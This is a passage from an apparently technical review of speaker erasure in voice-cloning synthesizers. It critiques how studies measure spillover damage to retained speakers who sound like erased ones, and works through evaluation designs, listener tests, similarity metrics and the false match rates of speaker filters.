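The left side can be positive even if damage increases with resemblance, as long as the original model's scores increase faster. Differences in recording quality could cause this, because a clean prompt gives a more reliable embedding than a noisy one, which might raise its SIM both with similar voices and with the model's imitation of it.

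Suppose that a clean prompt has a resemblance of 0.45 to an erased speaker, and its SIM falls from 0.70 under the original model to 0.65 under TGU. A noisy prompt has a resemblance of 0.15, and its SIM stays at 0.60. TGU's scores alone rise with resemblance, which could make it look as if erasure doesn't harm similar speakers, even though only the similar speaker's score fell. Comparing each prompt's score before and after erasure would avoid this mistake.

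The averages for prompts with similarity above 0.40 allow such a comparison for the group as a whole, and the results favor TGU. The original model's SIM on these prompts was 0.637, slightly below its overall average, so they weren't unusually easy to imitate. TGU also reduced SIM no more on them than elsewhere. High-quality prompts therefore probably didn't hide widespread damage in this group, though they could have hidden damage to its few most similar members.

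TGU's SIM also doesn't rise steadily with resemblance. It averaged 0.622 for the similar prompts and 0.631 overall, so the prompts most like an erased speaker scored slightly below average despite the positive correlation. The upward trend must come from prompts that are less similar to an erased speaker, where spillover is less of a concern.

Confusion between speakers would also not necessarily produce the strong negative correlation that Kim and colleagues expected. Suppose that 1% of the prompts lie three standard deviations above the average resemblance, and each loses 0.45 in SIM. The other prompts lose nothing, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and are unrelated to resemblance. The correlation would then be only about −0.12, even though the system had failed completely for the people most at risk. A modest positive correlation in the original model's scores would be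 enough to cancel it.

### How similar the similar speakers were

Kim and colleagues write that TGU maintains its performance even when a retained speaker's voice "closely resembles" an erased speaker's. That phrase overstates the similarity, since the two voices had a SIM just above 0.40, while two recordings of one person averaged 0.66.

The selection procedure also made 0.40 easier to reach. Only a prompt's highest score counted, so a prompt could qualify by matching one recording by chance, even if it scored much lower against the same person's other recordings. The similar group is therefore a set of prompts rather than people, and one reader may have had some prompts in the group and others outside it.

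Kim and colleagues drew the ten erased speakers at random from LibriHeavy readers with between 440 and 4,603 seconds of audio. Random selection prevented the researchers from choosing voices that are easy to erase, but it also meant that the test would include a near-double of an erased speaker only by chance. Ten erased speakers and 40 test readers make 400 pairs. If one pair of strangers in a thousand sounded as alike as siblings often do, the expected number of such pairs would be 0.4.

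TGU suppressed the erased speakers' voices even on new recordings, but on average it barely affected retained prompts with a SIM above 0.40. The output must therefore change from the speaker's own voice to another at some level of similarity between that of these prompts and that of two recordings by one person. The experiment doesn't show where, and twins or other close relatives may well fall within that range. Kim and colleagues selected prompts by SIM, not family relationship, and report no results for relatives.

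They also don't give the number of similar prompts, or of the readers who supplied them, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues reports standard deviations of roughly 0.09 to 0.11 for retained speakers' SIM under three other methods. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of an average is 0.022 over 20 prompts and 0.010 over 100. SGU's extra loss of 0.100 would be clear in either case, but gradient ascent's 0.032 could easily be due to chance with 20 prompts. Repeated clips from the same readers would increase the uncertainty.

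The paper doesn't break the results down by sex, age or accent either. If a group supplied few of the prompts, large losses among its members might barely change the average.

TGU's result may also depend on long training. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the TGU model for 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original VoiceBox. They repeated the experiment on LibriTTS, another audiobook corpus, again erasing ten speakers but training for only 10,000 steps. Average SIM for retained speakers fell from 0.610 to 0.548, more than three times the loss in the main experiment. The cause is unclear because both the corpus and the length of training changed. They give no separate figures for similar speakers in the LibriTTS experiment, so the evidence that TGU spares similar speakers comes only from the longer run.

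### What later studies measured

The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues used five of the same ten erased speakers. The cosines between the five speakers' average embeddings ranged from −0.120 to 0.233, well within the usual range for different people. The researchers present this as a strength because each request gives the model a distinct voice to remove. But it also means that the experiment never erased one speaker when a similar-sounding one was due to be erased later.

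When erasure requests arrive one after another, researchers could test for spillover by checking how well the model still imitates the second person after erasing only the first. The study reports each person's SIM for the original model and after their own erasure, but not at this intermediate point. For retained speakers, it reports averages over the LibriSpeech test set.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues likewise treat the retained speakers of StyleTTS2 as one group, whether they erase 1, 15 or 100 people. Their Forget Set Similarity score compares the speech generated from one erased speaker's prompt with the voices of the other erased speakers. A high score means the system has replaced one erased voice with something close to another. The score helps protect people who opted out, but it doesn't measure harm to retained speakers who sound like them.

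In their F5-TTS work, Lee and colleagues focus on how far speaker similarity (SIM) falls for people who have opted out and whether the output still matches the text.

TGU's good result for similar speakers may not hold for other synthesizers. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted the method to StyleTTS2 and erased 15 people's voices, those people's SIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.72, whereas replacing their prompts with another person's lowered it to 0.63. The synthesized voices of retained speakers also became somewhat less like the real ones.

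## How should damage to similar speakers be measured?

The average result for a random set of retained speakers can look good even if the system no longer imitates the few who sound like an erased speaker. Testing for spillover requires finding those few, measuring how the system's imitations of them change after the erasure, and checking whether its imitations of people with quite different voices get worse by just as much.

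### A before-and-after comparison

Close matches are rare, so the test needs a much larger pool of voices than the 40 readers in the LibriSpeech test set. It could run as follows:

1. For each erased speaker, the tester averages the speaker embeddings of several recordings, then does the same for everyone in the pool. The people whose averages lie closest to the erased speaker's form the similar group. The tester adds relatives of the erased speaker if recordings of them exist.
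2. Each similar speaker gets a distant counterpart of the same sex and about the same age, with the same accent and comparable recording quality. The counterpart's voice should be no closer to any erased speaker than a typical stranger's, and the original model should imitate both people about equally well.
3. The original and altered models read the same texts from the same voice prompts, starting from the same random noise.
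4. The tester scores each output against a recording of the speaker that did not serve as the prompt, and averages over the texts. This leaves each person with one score before the removal and one after.

If $b_i$ is person $i$'s score before and $a_i$ the score after, the extra change among similar speakers is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}(a_i-b_i)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}(a_j-b_j)$$

where $N$ is the similar group and $D$ the distant one. Suppose that speaker similarity (SIM) falls from 0.65 to 0.55 for similar speakers and from 0.65 to 0.63 for distant ones. Then $\Delta=-0.10-(-0.02)=-0.08$. The loss of 0.02 is general damage, and the other 0.08 goes with resemblance. The tester should report both parts, because a method that ruins everyone's voice equally has a $\Delta$ of zero. The published test of similar speakers allows nearly the same calculation, but its comparison group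 was all retained prompts and not a matched distant group.

Matching matters because people who resemble an erased speaker usually share that person's sex and often their accent. If a method damaged all women's voices more than men's, an unmatched comparison after a woman's voice was erased would make this look like an effect of resemblance.

A design that takes more training avoids most of the matching. The tester trains one copy of the model to erase Anna and another to erase Beth, whose voice is very different. People who sound like Anna are the similar group in the copy without Anna and the distant group in the copy without Beth. Comparing each person's results across the two copies largely cancels out the effects of accent and microphone.

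Two further controls show how much scores change without any erasure. Running the original model twice with different starting noise measures the ordinary variation between outputs. Giving the original model the same amount of extra training as the erased model, but only on retained speakers, measures the effect of the training itself.

### How an average hides the people who lose most

Suppose that the similar group has 40 people. Three of them lose 0.30 in SIM and the others lose nothing. The average loss is

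$$\frac{3\times0.30}{40}=0.0225$$

which is about as small as the 0.018 that TGU cost the average retained prompt. The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from roughly −0.003 to 0.048, so a standard significance test wouldn't even rule out that there was no loss at all. The median loss is zero. But if the three people started at 0.65, they are now at 0.35, far below the 0.57 to 0.76 that is typical of two real recordings of one person.

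A report of the test should therefore give every speaker's change and the average for the worst-affected tenth. In the example, the worst tenth is four people with an average loss of 0.225, ten times the overall figure.

The tenth of similar speakers with the largest losses needs a separate comparison, because some scores will fall by chance. If the erasure had no effect and scores only fluctuated at random with a standard deviation of 0.03, this worst tenth would still show an average loss of about 0.05. The tester can compare it with the worst tenth of the distant group, or use half of the texts to identify the worst-affected speakers and the other half to measure their loss.

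A plot of each person's loss against their similarity to the nearest erased speaker would show the similarity at which losses begin to rise. Losses might stay near zero over most of the range and rise steeply only for the people who sound most like an erased speaker, a pattern that a correlation can miss. These people matter most, and the test will include few of them unless the tester has searched for them.

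If none of 40 similar speakers suffers a serious loss, the true rate of serious losses among such speakers could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a group of 40 would show no serious losses about 5% of the time, since $0.93^{40}\approx0.05$.

The confidence intervals have to reflect the number of people, not the number of recordings. If each of 40 people supplies 25 clips, and the changes in any two clips by one person have a correlation of 0.5, the real standard error is $\sqrt{1+24\times0.5}\approx3.6$ times the one calculated by treating all 1,000 clips as independent. Kim and colleagues must have treated individual recordings as independent in their significance tests on retained speakers, because those tests have 768 degrees of freedom within methods, far more than 40 readers would allow.

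Resampling can estimate the uncertainty in the measured damage. The software draws people at random with replacement, keeps all of each person's clips together, and recalculates the damage. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Speakers who resemble the same erased person are all affected by that person's removal, so the software should draw erased speakers first and then the speakers who resemble them. With only ten erased speakers, the interval will probably be wide.

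### Why AUC and spk-ZRF don't fill the gap

Researchers have proposed two scores that go beyond average SIM. Neither singles out similar speakers.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC) because raw SIM is hard to interpret without knowing the embedding model, and because averages don't show how far two distributions overlap. They calculate SIM between prompt and output for retained speakers ($s_r$) and for erased speakers ($s_f$). The AUC is the chance that a random score from the retained set is higher than a random score from the erased set, with ties counting half:

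$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_r>s_f)+\tfrac12P(s_r=s_f)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen retained score is as likely to be above a randomly chosen erased score as below it, and 1 means that every retained score is above every erased one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an embedding model stretches or shifts the scale.

The AUC weights all retained speakers equally, so damage to a few of them barely changes it. If 1% of retained speakers came out just like erased ones and the system separated the rest perfectly, the AUC would be $0.99+0.01\times0.5=0.995$. The AUC would stay at 1 even if every retained speaker's SIM fell from 0.87 to 0.75, as long as all erased speakers stayed below 0.75. Restricting the retained set to similar speakers would solve the first problem but not the second, because the AUC doesn't compare the system with the original model.

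The other score, spk-ZRF (speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting), is Kim and colleagues' measure of how random the output voice is. For each text, the altered model speaks from a voice prompt, and the original model speaks without one, in a random voice. A speaker embedding model turns both outputs into embeddings, and a softmax function turns each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the results for text $i$, then

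$$\text{spk-ZRF}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}(p_i,q_i)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Kim and colleagues want a high score for erased speakers, whose voices should be unpredictable. For retained speakers, they want the score to match the original model's score of 0.857.

SGU's spk-ZRF score for retained speakers was 0.860, almost exactly on target, although their average SIM had dropped from 0.649 to 0.523. The model retrained from scratch kept a SIM of 0.643 but had a spk-ZRF score of only 0.823. Judging retention by spk-ZRF would therefore favor the more damaging method. This can happen because spk-ZRF compares a person's output with an unrelated random voice, not with that person's own voice.

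spk-ZRF also probably does not give higher scores to models whose output voices vary. The JSD is convex, so if the output voices are independent of the random ones, a model that always produced the average of the distributions $p_i$ would score at least as well as one that varied. A model that always used the same average voice could therefore be scored as random.

### What each kind of measurement can detect

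Similar speakers can suffer in several ways, and no measurement covers all of them. The table shows what a tester should expect from each.

| Effect on the speaker | SIM | Word error rate (WER) | Predicted naturalness | Refusal rate | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech in another voice | Falls | Little change | Little change | No change | Notice |
| Right voice, garbled words | May not change | Rises | Usually falls | No change | Notice |
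| Right voice, weaker accent | May not change | May improve | Probably no change | No change | Notice if asked |
| No speech at all | No score | No score | No score | Rises | Nothing to judge |

WER and predicted naturalness can both stay good when a synthesizer produces the wrong voice, because they measure only whether the speech is clear and natural. Lertpetchpun and colleagues put a speaker filter in front of StyleTTS2 to block one person, but the filter also replaced retained speakers' prompts with other people's. Retained speakers' SIM fell from 0.87 to 0.63 because the speech was in other people's voices, while their WER improved from 2.75% to 2.47% and their predicted naturalness stayed at 4.29 out of 5.

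Refusals can distort the other measures. If the system refuses ten of 100 similar speakers, there is no audio to score for those ten, and the average SIM of the other 90 may look perfect. The tester should count each person's refusals over several prompts, because being blocked one time in five is still a nuisance.

Accent should be measured separately. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three voice-cloning services to clone 20 speakers of heavily accented Mandarin and 20 speakers of standard Mandarin. They measured the distance between real and cloned speech with five embedding models. With one model, ECAPA-TDNN, the distance was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard speakers. But accented speakers' real recordings also differed more from one another. After Yang and colleagues subtracted this variation,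 the distances were 0.074 for accented speakers and 0.079 for standard speakers, and none of the five models showed a reliable difference between the groups.

The 67 listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals, although the difference was reliable for only two of the three services. They also found clones easier to understand than real speech, and the gain was larger for accented speakers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the services had weakened the accents.

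No voice was erased in this study, but it shows how a tester could miss damage to a similar speaker's voice. If erasing one person pushed a similar speaker's output towards a standard accent, SIM might barely change and the speech might become easier to transcribe. Asking listeners from the speaker's region whether the accent has changed would help detect this. But an accent rating can't replace SIM, because a different person from the same town would also rate well.

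### How well SIM agrees with human listeners

Testers use SIM to find people who sound alike and to judge whether an output still sounds like its speaker. Recent comparisons with human judgments suggest that it works rather badly for the first purpose and moderately well for the second.

The largest comparison is *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which contains 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. For each judgment, a listener heard two recordings and decided whether they came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and the recordings included clones and blends of two voices. When listeners heard a clone and a real recording of its source, they took them for different people in 41% of responses. They made the same mistake in 31% of responses to two real recordings of one person, so cloning added about ten percentage points.

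Tang and Groh tested 11 speech models on how well the cosine between two embeddings predicted the share of listeners who answered "same". The best, Resemblyzer, reached a correlation of 0.656. It explained 61% of the variation that any model could explain, given how much the listeners disagreed.

All 11 models also overestimated similarity when a clone or blend had a high cosine with a real recording. Listeners answered "same" less often than the results for real pairs would predict. Kim and colleagues judged their models' SIM against scores for pairs of real recordings, so an output that looks acceptable by that standard may still sound like someone else. Comparing outputs from before and after the erasure reduces this problem, because an overestimate that applies equally to both cancels out. The comparison doesn't help if the erasure changes something that the embedding barely reflects.

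To find similar speakers, a model must rank different people by how alike they sound. Tang and Groh tested this on pairs of speakers with the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group, as a search for similar voices would turn up. The rank correlation with listeners' judgments was 0.542 for Resemblyzer and between 0.34 and 0.48 for nine of the other ten models.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, found even weaker agreement for many speaker recognition models. They trained models under 35 conditions and compared them with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. Rank correlations with the ratings were between 0.08 and 0.30 for models trained to classify recordings by speaker, a standard approach, and between 0.40 and 0.50 for models trained to compare recordings with an average for each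 speaker.

Each pair had only about two ratings, and the resulting noise lowers all of these correlations. But noise can't explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because Chen and colleagues used the same ratings for both. Picking the most accurate recognizer wouldn't help a tester either, because the rank correlation between a model's equal error rate and its agreement with listeners was only 0.07 across the 35 conditions.

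Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to classification, which spreads speakers over many directions in the embedding space, whereas people judge voices by a few broad qualities. Their evidence is fairly strong. When they cut the embeddings of the worst-matching model from 192 numbers to three, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Its equal error rate also rose, from 1.6% to 20.5%, so the model that ranked resemblance best was poor at recognizing people.

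Suppose that the rank correlation between embedding scores and listener scores is 0.4 and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Only about a quarter of the voices in the closest tenth by embedding would then also be in the closest tenth according to listeners. A spillover test that uses embeddings to choose the similar group might therefore miss most of the people whom friends would confuse with the erased speaker.

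Listeners' similarity rankings may not match the synthesizer's behavior either. Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, compared the internal representations of 43 speech and audio models with human ratings of Japanese and English speakers. Agreement was partial, varied widely by model and layer, and was relatively low for Qwen3-TTS, a speech synthesizer. An erasure works on the synthesizer's own representation of voices, so it could affect people whose voices both listeners and a recognizer can tell apart from the erased one. The safest similar group therefore combines the voices nearest to the erased one according to a recognizer, human ratings and the synthesizer's internal vectors. The tester can then check which of the three best predicts the damage.

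### Choosing and scoring speakers with the same model

If the same embedding model both selects the similar speakers and scores their output, its errors affect both steps. For example, if its embeddings hardly reflect accent, the tester will leave out people who resemble the erased speaker mainly in accent, and the scores will hardly change if someone's output loses its accent. The results would not reveal either error. Kim and colleagues' test of similar speakers has this weakness because they used one embedding model for both steps.

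The problem is worse if the embedding model used for measurement was also used to build the synthesizer. Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, trained three versions of a synthesizer, each with a different speaker embedding model. They used the embedding model both to represent the target voice and to score the synthesizer's output during training. They cloned the voices of 24 people and evaluated the results with four embedding models and 23 listeners.

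Listeners rated the version trained with x-vectors, an older type of embedding, lowest for likeness, at an average of 41 out of 100, compared with 47 for the version trained with the synthesizer's usual embedding model. Its output was also clearly further from the real voices when measured with two of the embedding models, ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet. But the three versions were nearly level when measured with x-vectors. Training against x-vectors may have taught the synthesizer to score well on that measure without sounding more like the person. This can't be the whole explanation, because the three versions were also close together when measured with Resemblyzer, which wasn't used in training.

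The remedy is to score the output with an embedding model that was not used in the selection, the training or any speaker filter. That model should also have been trained on different recordings, or it may share the same errors. This is difficult because many recognizers are trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, including all six dedicated speaker recognition models in Tang and Groh's comparison. New recordings for scoring also help, because if one clip landed near the erased speaker by chance, a new one probably won't.

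### Asking people

Even independent models can make the same mistakes, so the test also needs human listeners, whose ratings depend on what they are asked to judge. Kim and colleagues asked listeners to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise as well as the voice. The listeners rated two real recordings of the same retained speaker at 3.70 out of 5 for similarity, but rated the original model's clones at 4.47. A clone can copy the room and the microphone from its prompt, whereas a second real recording may come from a different session, so these ratings partly measure how well the recording conditions match.

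A better test would have listeners compare each output with a real recording from another day and ask them only whether the two come from the same person. Listeners shouldn't know which model produced the output. Some pairs should be two real recordings of one person, to show how often these listeners fail to recognize that both come from the same speaker.

Tang and Groh's data can also help estimate how many listeners to recruit. Their reliability score estimates how closely the results would agree with those from another group of the same size. The score was 0.87 for pairs of real recordings by one speaker, which had about 40 judgments each, and 0.58 for pairs of a clone and its source speaker, which had about ten each. Testing 40 similar speakers and 40 distant ones, with one text each before and after the removal, takes 160 pairs. At 40 judgments per pair, the test needs 6,400 judgments,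 or about 460 listeners if each completes 14 trials, the median in Tang and Groh's study.

Most of those listeners will not know the speakers, so they are more likely than friends to mistake two recordings of one person for two people. A smaller panel of relatives and colleagues could judge the synthesized voices of the people with the largest losses. These panelists know how the speaker sounds on different days, and they would be the ones receiving messages in the synthesized voice.

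## What happens when a filter decides who counts as the erased speaker?

An operator can also leave the synthesizer unchanged and rely on a speaker filter, which compares the embedding of a voice prompt with those of everyone on the list of erased speakers. If any similarity score exceeds a threshold, the filter may refuse the request, replace the prompt with someone else's, or alter the synthesizer's internal signals while it generates speech, depending on the system.

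Spillover then takes the form of false matches. A retained speaker whose prompt matches gets the full treatment meant for the erased speaker, even if the prompt barely crossed the threshold, while other retained speakers get exactly what the original model would have given them. How many people are affected depends on the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people in which the system wrongly decides they are the same person. How badly they are affected depends on what the system does after a match.

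### A filter that matched almost everyone

Lertpetchpun and colleagues put a filter in front of StyleTTS2 as a simple baseline for their training methods. The filter uses embeddings from WavLM, a Microsoft speech model, to compare each prompt with every recording of every erased speaker. If any cosine similarity exceeds 0.86, the filter discards the prompt and draws retained speakers' prompts at random until one scores below 0.86. The researchers also tested an ideal filter, which replaces prompts in the same way but is given each prompt's speaker identity.

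The table gives SIM and AUC for both filters, run with different numbers of erased speakers, some from StyleTTS2's training data and some from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation between retained and erased speakers, and 1 means complete separation.

| Erased speakers | Retained SIM, no filter | Retained SIM, 0.86 filter | Erased SIM, 0.86 filter | AUC, 0.86 filter | AUC, ideal filter |
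|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from training data | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15, from training data | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100, from training data | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1, from outside | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 15, from outside | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

When the filter was meant to block a single speaker who appeared in the training data, retained speakers did no better than that speaker. The ideal filter left retained speakers at their original SIM in all five settings.

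Lertpetchpun and colleagues don't report how many retained prompts the filter replaced, but the scores allow an estimate. Suppose that a retained speaker whose prompt the filter replaces scores the same, on average, as an erased speaker whose prompt it replaces. If the filter replaces a share $f$ of the retained prompts, then in the first setting

$$0.87\,(1-f)+0.63\,f=0.63$$

which gives $f=1$. The same calculation for one erased speaker from outside the training data gives $f=0.20/0.26\approx0.77$. These are inferences from rounded averages, but they suggest that the filter wrongly replaced most retained prompts, and in some settings nearly all of them.

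The filter hid the erased speaker, whose SIM fell from 0.88 to 0.63, just as it did under the ideal filter. The AUC was low because the filter also hid almost everyone else. Lertpetchpun and colleagues therefore seem to misplace the fault when they conclude that the filter "provides little privacy benefit".

### Would another threshold or a better verifier fix this?

The threshold of 0.86 comes from example code on the model card for Microsoft's *wavlm-base-plus-sv*, the version of WavLM that the filter uses. A comment beside the number reads "the optimal threshold is dataset-dependent". Lertpetchpun and colleagues used the threshold unchanged on a set of audiobook recordings.

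The example code compares two recordings, whereas the filter compares each prompt with all of an erased speaker's recordings and acts on the highest score, so each added recording creates another chance for a false match. If a stranger's prompt had a 3% chance of scoring above 0.86 against any one recording, and the erased speaker had 100 recordings, the chance of at least one match would be $1-0.97^{100}\approx95\%$, assuming independent errors. This could explain why a list with only one name matched almost everyone.

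Comparing the prompt with one average embedding per erased speaker would remove those extra chances, but probably wouldn't make 0.86 a good threshold. In the setting with 15 erased speakers from the training data, Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared the original model's output for each speaker with the average embeddings of the other 14. The closest of the 14 scored 0.91 on average, so different people often score above 0.86 with this embedding model. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more of the erased speaker's own prompts. They tested only one threshold, so it is unknown how well WavLM could balance these two errors.

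Other verifiers, which are systems that judge whether two recordings come from the same person, do much better. *VoxWatch* (2023), a benchmark for checking voices against a list, uses interviews with 1,211 celebrities. Each listed person contributes 30 seconds of speech, and each test clip lasts five seconds. The system flags a clip if its score against anyone on the list exceeds a threshold. With 50 people on the list and a threshold at which 5% of their clips went undetected, a publicly available verifier called ResNet-34 wrongly flagged 2.4% of clips from other people.

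The recordings and scoring differ from those in the StyleTTS2 experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference between 2.4% with 50 names and nearly 100% with one is large enough that most of the StyleTTS2 filter's false matches were probably avoidable. A better verifier and a threshold chosen for the task would help a great deal. However, some voice prompts are shorter than the five-second clips, and *VoxWatch* found that shorter clips produce more errors.

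### What TruS would do to a wrongly matched person

The StyleTTS2 filter replaces a matched speaker's voice completely. TruS, an activation steering method for F5-TTS by Lee and colleagues, is designed to remove what makes the voice recognizable while keeping the words and the manner of speaking. It stores embeddings for people who have opted out, and for these people it changes the synthesizer's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The weights stay the same, so TruS needs no training.

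It works as follows:

1. In advance, the software runs F5-TTS on recordings of 30 retained speakers, one recording each. It averages the activations at every layer $\ell$ and every generation step $t$ to get a prototype $P^{(\ell,t)}$, which represents a generic voice.
2. For an opted-out speaker, the software takes the activations $X^{(\ell,t)}$ and computes the direction from the generic voice to this particular one, scaled to length 1:

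$$S^{(\ell,t)}=\frac{X^{(\ell,t)}-P^{(\ell,t)}}{\lVert X^{(\ell,t)}-P^{(\ell,t)}\rVert}$$

3. It then selects the places where the speaker differs most from the prototype. It calculates the cosine between $X$ and $P$ at each layer and step, and averages over the steps to get one value per layer. It selects the layers whose value is below $\tau=\mu+k\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across layers. Within each selected layer, it intervenes only at steps where the cosine is below that layer's average.
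4. At the selected points, it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the speaker's direction:

$$X'=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S,\qquad \alpha=1.2$$

With $\alpha=1$, this subtraction would remove the part along $S$ exactly. With $\alpha=1.2$, it overshoots and leaves a fifth of the original amount pointing the opposite way.

The main experiments use $k=1$. Lee and colleagues write that a larger $k$ selects fewer layers, but their rule selects the layers below the threshold, so a larger $k$ must select at least as many. Their results fit the rule rather than that statement. For ten erased speakers from the training data, SIM was 0.657 without TruS, 0.567 with $k=-1$, and 0.477 with $k=1$.

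For retained speakers, the paper reports a SIM of 0.678 and a WER of 1.95%, the same as for unmodified F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues copied these scores from the original model instead of measuring them again, reasoning that TruS steers the output only for people who have opted out. That holds if the system always identifies correctly who has opted out. The paper gives neither a threshold nor an error rate for that step, and its experiments contain no false matches.

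The effect on a wrongly matched person depends on where the direction $S$ comes from, and the paper is ambiguous about this. It describes TruS as computing the steering vectors during generation in one place and as applying a "pre-computed" vector in another. If TruS computes $S$ from the incoming prompt, a wrongly matched sister would lose what distinguishes her own voice from the generic one, and a stranger who barely crossed the threshold would lose as much as a near-double. If $S$ comes from a stored recording of the erased speaker, the sister would lose only the part of her activations that lies along the erased speaker's direction, and closer matches would probably lose more.

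Lee and colleagues treated ten LibriSpeech readers, none of whom were in the training data, as opted out and steered the output for their prompts. Speaker similarity (SIM) fell from 0.668 to 0.488, and word error rate (WER) rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. A retained speaker whom the filter matched by mistake would presumably get similar results, with a voice that sounds considerably less like their own and about 60% more transcription errors. The output would probably still convey the prompt's emotion. On recordings of actors expressing different emotions, similarity in emotion between the prompt and the output fell only from 0.732 to 0.723.

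Lee and colleagues chose their settings to suit people who had opted out, and other settings would do less harm to someone matched by mistake. With 50 speakers in the prototype instead of 30, WER for the LibriSpeech readers was 2.35% and SIM was almost the same, at 0.484. They kept 30 because it worked better on speakers from the training data. With $k=-1$ and 30 speakers, WER was 2.30% and SIM was 0.551, so a wrongly matched person would keep more of their voice, but so would an erased speaker.

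### How false matches grow with the list

A retained speaker has to avoid matching anyone on the list, and every new name adds another comparison. If each comparison has a false match rate of $p$, and the errors are independent, a person passes all $N$ comparisons with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of a wrong block is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| False match rate per comparison | 10 names | 100 names | 1,000 names | 10,000 names |
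|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A verifier that confuses one pair of strangers in a thousand would wrongly block most of the people who use the service if the list had 1,000 names. Keeping wrong blocks to 1% of users with a list that long requires a false match rate of about one in 100,000 for each comparison.

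Researchers studied this problem long before anyone proposed erasing voices from synthesizers, because police and banks also check callers against lists. Singer and Reynolds (2004), in *Analysis of multitarget detection for speaker and language recognition*, analyzed it in theory and in experiments. In an appendix on the effect of list size, the defense contractor Raytheon BBN (2015) assumes, as the formula does, that the system accepts or rejects each listed speaker independently.

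In *VoxWatch*, the share of outsiders' clips that ResNet-34 wrongly flagged rose from 2.4% to 16.1% when the list grew from 50 to 500 names, with a threshold that missed 5% of listed people's clips in both cases. The formula predicts a rise to 21.6%, since a rate of 2.4% with 50 names implies $p\approx0.049\%$. The threshold may have differed slightly between the two lists, but a smaller rise is also what one would expect if some people match much more easily than others.

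An operator can offset the growth in false alarms with a stricter threshold, but then more erased speakers get through. When *VoxWatch* held false alarms at 0.5% and lengthened the list from 50 to 500 names, the share of listed people's clips that ResNet-34 missed rose from 10.1% to 21.1%. Someone trying to fake an erased speaker's voice could then expect about one clip in five to pass. *Analysis of Top-K Strategies for Open-Set Speaker Identification Applications* finds that a threshold set for comparing two recordings shouldn't be reused for searching a list. In its tests, passing the best few matches to a human analyst improved detection only a little and added a lot of work.

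A stronger verifier raises fewer false alarms. ResNet-124, a larger network, wrongly flagged only 3.7% of outsiders' clips with 1,210 names on the list, while again missing 5% of listed people's clips. Adjusting its scores for recording quality and similar factors lowered the rate to 2.9%. Averaging its scores with those of another verifier cut false alarms by 44% compared with the better of the two. Adaptive score normalization, a common technique that rescales each score using comparisons with other speakers, reliably helped only the weaker ResNet-34. False alarms still rose as the list grew for every system, including the combined one.

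By the formula, a 3.7% rate with 1,210 names corresponds to about one false match in 32,000 comparisons. Even at that accuracy, a service with a million users would wrongly match about 37,000 of them, if each submitted one clip and the results carried over from celebrity interviews.

### Why the same people would match again and again

The formula gives every retained speaker the same risk, but a few people have many listed voices close to theirs and most people have none. Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Biometrics Security*, show that a verifier's overall false match rate is an average of separate rates for every pair of speakers. If $p_{ij}$ is the rate for retained speaker $i$ and erased speaker $j$, and errors for a given pair are otherwise independent, the chance that $i$ matches someone on the list is

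$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}(1-p_{ij})$$

Suppose that a tenth of the population lives in a crowded region of the embedding space, where many voices lie close together, and has a false match rate of 0.91% per comparison. Everyone else has a rate of 0.01%. The average is still 0.1%, as in the first row of the table above. The outcomes are very different, though:

| Names on the list | Simple formula | Crowded tenth | Everyone else | Average over all |
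|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 60% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 18.6% |

The average risk is lower than the formula predicts because a person who matches several entries is counted only once. But with 1,000 names, almost everyone in the crowded tenth would match at least one. The filter would block 18.6% of prompts overall, and more than half of those blocks would fall on this tenth of users. An operator who saw only the overall rate might think the blocks were an occasional nuisance for all users.

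A person whose voice is close to an erased speaker's will tend to score high every time, so recording a new clip wouldn't help them much, though it probably would if the filter's errors were independent. Sholokhov and colleagues found that scores between a speaker and the most similar other person varied less from recording to recording than scores between random pairs. For men, under a verifier based on x-vectors, the standard deviation was 7.5 for the most similar pairs and 9.6 for random pairs. A person with a similar voice would therefore be blocked or allowed fairly consistently, depending on whether they typically score above or below the threshold.

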